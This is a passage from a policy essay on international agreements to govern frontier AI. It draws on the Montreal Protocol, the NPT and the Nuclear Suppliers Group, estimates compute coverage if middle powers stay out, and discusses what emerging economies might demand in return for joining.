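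Giving countries technology and money makes it cheaper for them to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but India and China still held out because both expected their people to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators. In London in June 1990, the parties created a fund to pay for replacing the chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

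Supplier controls work on states that incentives have not persuaded to join an agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. India refused to join because the treaty recognised as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Brazil had similar objections and stayed out until 1998. The treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined.

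In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. From 1992 its members refused major nuclear exports to any state, other than the five nuclear powers, that would not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. The group now has 48 members, including Brazil, South Africa, Türkiye and Kazakhstan.

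The controls kept India from getting foreign reactors and fuel for decades, but they did not stop it from testing weapons again in 1998. Pakistan followed within weeks. In September 2008, under pressure from Washington, the suppliers exempted India from the inspection rule after it agreed to place its civilian reactors under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt on testing. India gained access to nuclear trade without joining the treaty. A large country that can wait may therefore get better terms than small countries that signed early.

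The NPT did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though India never joined. President Kennedy had worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. An AI agreement that left out one capable state might do as well at limiting the number of developers, but it would fail if a single model could cause a catastrophe. India would find advanced chips much harder to make at home than plutonium, but nuclear suppliers had 34 years to pressure India, and a prohibited training run might take a few weeks.

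### A worked example of coverage

The example estimates how much frontier training an agreement would cover if some middle powers refused to join. It uses the location of AI computing power as a stand-in for the location of training.

For the present, the table uses the shares given above for the United States and China, and assumes that the Gulf states, India and Brazil have 1% each. For 2031, it uses Europe 2031's forecast of 370 gigawatts, 84% of it in the United States and China. It assumes that builders complete every large project announced in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil, a total of 16 gigawatts: 8.5 in the Gulf, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil. The last column assumes that these countries build three times as much, 48 gigawatts, while everyone else builds what was forecast. This raises the world total to 402 gigawatts and lowers the share of the United States and China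 to (0.84 × 370) / 402 = 77%.

| Who joins | Now | 2031, announced projects built | 2031, three times as much built |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 82% | 84% | 77% |
| And the Gulf states | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| And India | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| And Brazil | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Gulf states, India and Brazil alone | 3% | 4% | 12% |

Losing China would reduce the agreement's coverage by ten percentage points today, more than three times the reduction from losing the Gulf, India and Brazil together. Europe, Japan, Malaysia and other places hold the remaining 15%, so together they matter more than any of the focus countries. A deal between Washington and Beijing could cover more than these figures indicate if it bound companies wherever they trained. It would then cover almost all frontier training now, because every frontier developer is American or Chinese. It would cover an OpenAI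 training run in Abu Dhabi even if the Emirates had not signed, although inspectors might not get into the building.

Shares are a reasonable measure for testing and reporting rules, which depend on total effort, but a poor one for a ban, which depends on how quickly the largest site outside the agreement could finish a forbidden run. Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts could complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days but would need more than three years for 10^28. If the agreement banned only runs above 10^28 operations, the Emirates' absence would do no harm yet. A finished 5-gigawatt campus, however, could complete a run of that size in about seven weeks. Better chips would shorten all these times.

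The Gulf states' absence would therefore matter first, but how soon would depend on the limit. If the cap were set at today's legal thresholds, their absence would matter already. If it were a hundred times higher, their absence would begin to matter once the Gulf had several gigawatts of data center capacity, perhaps around 2030. India's absence would matter next, if its announced sites were built, and Brazil's would matter last. One of the Indian sites, running at an average of 1.7 gigawatts, would need about five months to perform 10^28 operations, long enough for other governments to notice and object.

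The order is convenient for negotiators, because the Gulf states, which need American chip licences, are also the easiest to bring in.

India's absence would be more serious for rules about misuse. India has one of the largest populations of AI users, so its police and emergency teams would see attacks that nobody in California would. An incident-reporting system without them would miss many attacks.

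### Could middle powers lead?

Middle powers might start without the United States and China if those two will not act. Under the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, members would ban the development of superintelligence at home, then recruit other countries by rewarding members and increasing pressure on outsiders as the group grew. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says this pressure would include threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the United States, an ally of many likely members.

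Leicht calls the plan admirably honest because he thinks nothing milder would change American behaviour, but he also thinks it is too severe for any government to accept. Members could not back out halfway, and each could gain a lot by leaving first, since it might be rewarded with the chips and models that the others had given up. Events in 2026 support him on this point, as governments kept joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, even during the June cut-off.

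The closest precedent, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, is also discouraging. In 2017, 122 states adopted it over the objections of the nuclear powers, and it took effect in January 2021. South Africa, Indonesia and Kazakhstan have ratified it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty's supporters hope to make the weapons shameful, which may take generations.

Leicht's argument extends beyond this plan. He thinks foreign rules influence American developers only while few politicians are paying attention, and that the European Union's data law benefited from being early and technical. AI is now a prominent issue everywhere, and a developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the US government to threaten retaliation. He expects nothing from red lines or a ban on superintelligence because the UN has no real power over a matter if a major power objects.

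He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports and leads officials in middle powers to stop listening to advocates who ask them to use their limited influence over Washington for the good of the world. He would rather those advocates help governments defend against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue, and avoid wars caused by uneven access to the technology.

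Leicht makes a good argument about leverage and a weaker one about credibility. Washington accepted an incident channel in 2026, but it negotiated with Beijing, and no middle power seems to have forced it to. Leicht gives few concrete cases of officials who stopped listening to safety advocates, so it is hard to judge how large that effect is. It would also be hard to label a government European if it copied duties from California, New York or Illinois.

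Another reply is that defences at home can't stop a developer abroad from losing control of a model, though they help against fraud and would help somewhat against a released pathogen. Leicht could answer that governments shouldn't spend effort on dangers they can't influence. That is right about threats against Washington, but these governments control some useful measures directly. The Emirates could require data centres to report very large customers, and India could make the same reporting a condition of its chip subsidies. Neither government would be telling America what to do, and the information would serve the national interest that Leicht wants advocates to respect.

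Some middle powers have leverage over chips. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Leicht accepts that countries in this supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be economic suicide unless their prospects became so bad that they had little to lose. None of the seven focus countries has comparable leverage. A middle-power coalition strong enough to press the United States would have to be led by the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose governments are among the least likely to take the risk.

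### Does coordination have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House doubts that either great powers or middle powers will build a durable system in calm times. It expects one only when doing nothing becomes clearly worse politically than coordinating, which probably means after a disaster. Nuclear suppliers, for example, organised only after India's nuclear test. The Montreal Protocol is a partial counterexample, since governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that the chemicals it restricted caused the Antarctic ozone hole. But the hole was already in the news, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI has no substitute that would let developers stop without losing money.

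The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a small test of this view. Two months later, Washington and Beijing had an incident channel. But they had agreed to reopen talks before the break-in, so the break-in can at most explain how quickly they set up the channel.

Waiting for a crisis is risky even if Chatham House is right. The crisis may do damage that no treaty can repair, and governments may not agree on what caused it. If an epidemic began after someone had used a model to design a pathogen, investigators might argue for years over whether the model had helped.

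A crisis is also more likely to produce an agreement if governments already have a text to work from. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September governments had adopted conventions on early notification and on assistance after nuclear accidents. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects. As Leicht acknowledges, advocates of red lines make a similar case that a text that changes nothing now would be available when politicians suddenly needed one.

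Middle powers can do some of this preparation themselves. In its June comment, Chatham House favours coordination among middle powers over alignment, in which a country offers one great power data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for AI. The network of AI safety institutes could share threat information and support rapid-response teams across borders. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host backchannels in case the US-China talks stall. Middle powers could also bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which need trusting customers and stable markets.

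The June cut-off, nine days after the comment appeared, exposed a weakness in the bargaining idea. A bloc that had won access from Anthropic would still have lost it unless it also had a promise from Washington.

### What emerging economies would want in return

Countries would want different things in return for joining, but most of their demands would probably concern access to models, computing power and a say in decisions. India and many poorer countries judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms, according to GCSP. Chatham House finds that many of these governments prioritize infrastructure, training data and computing resources over writing their own rules.

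Members of an agreement might promise not to cut off one another's access to frontier models without notice and a stated security reason, which would address the fear that arose in June 2026. Washington would dislike this because it has just used the power it would be giving up. A narrower promise might be easier to get. An agreement could guarantee the central banks and cyber-emergency teams of member states early use of models like Mythos for defence, and leave general release to the developer. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos in the spring to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations, because the model could find flaws in almost any software.

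Computing power would cost more. At the price of Stargate UAE, 100 megawatts costs about $3 billion, so building that much in each of India, Brazil, Indonesia, Türkiye and South Africa would cost about $15 billion. That is about 3% of what the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates don't need this help. They want lasting permission to import chips, which only the US government can give.

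Rewarding countries with chips would create places where someone could break the agreement, since each of those 100-megawatt sites could complete 10^26 operations in about 24 days. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem in 1974, when India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The donors would have to require a register of large users from the first day, while they could still withhold equipment.

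Some older institutions share votes among states without giving each one a veto. The executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members each from developing and developed countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. The IAEA reserves some seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the rest by regional election. India has sat on that board since the agency began in 1957, although it has never joined the NPT.

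The Indian seat is a possible model for handling a holdout on AI. A government that refused to accept a limit on training could still belong to the agency, send it incident reports and help decide how to spend its money. The United States and China would not let India or Brazil outvote them on limits for their own developers, but they might share control over testing standards, funds and access. India would recognise this arrangement from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a few states kept the dangerous technology and the rest got help with the safe uses. Its acceptance might depend on whether the limits applied to American and Chinese companies from the start, since the nuclear powers promised to disarm without setting a date.
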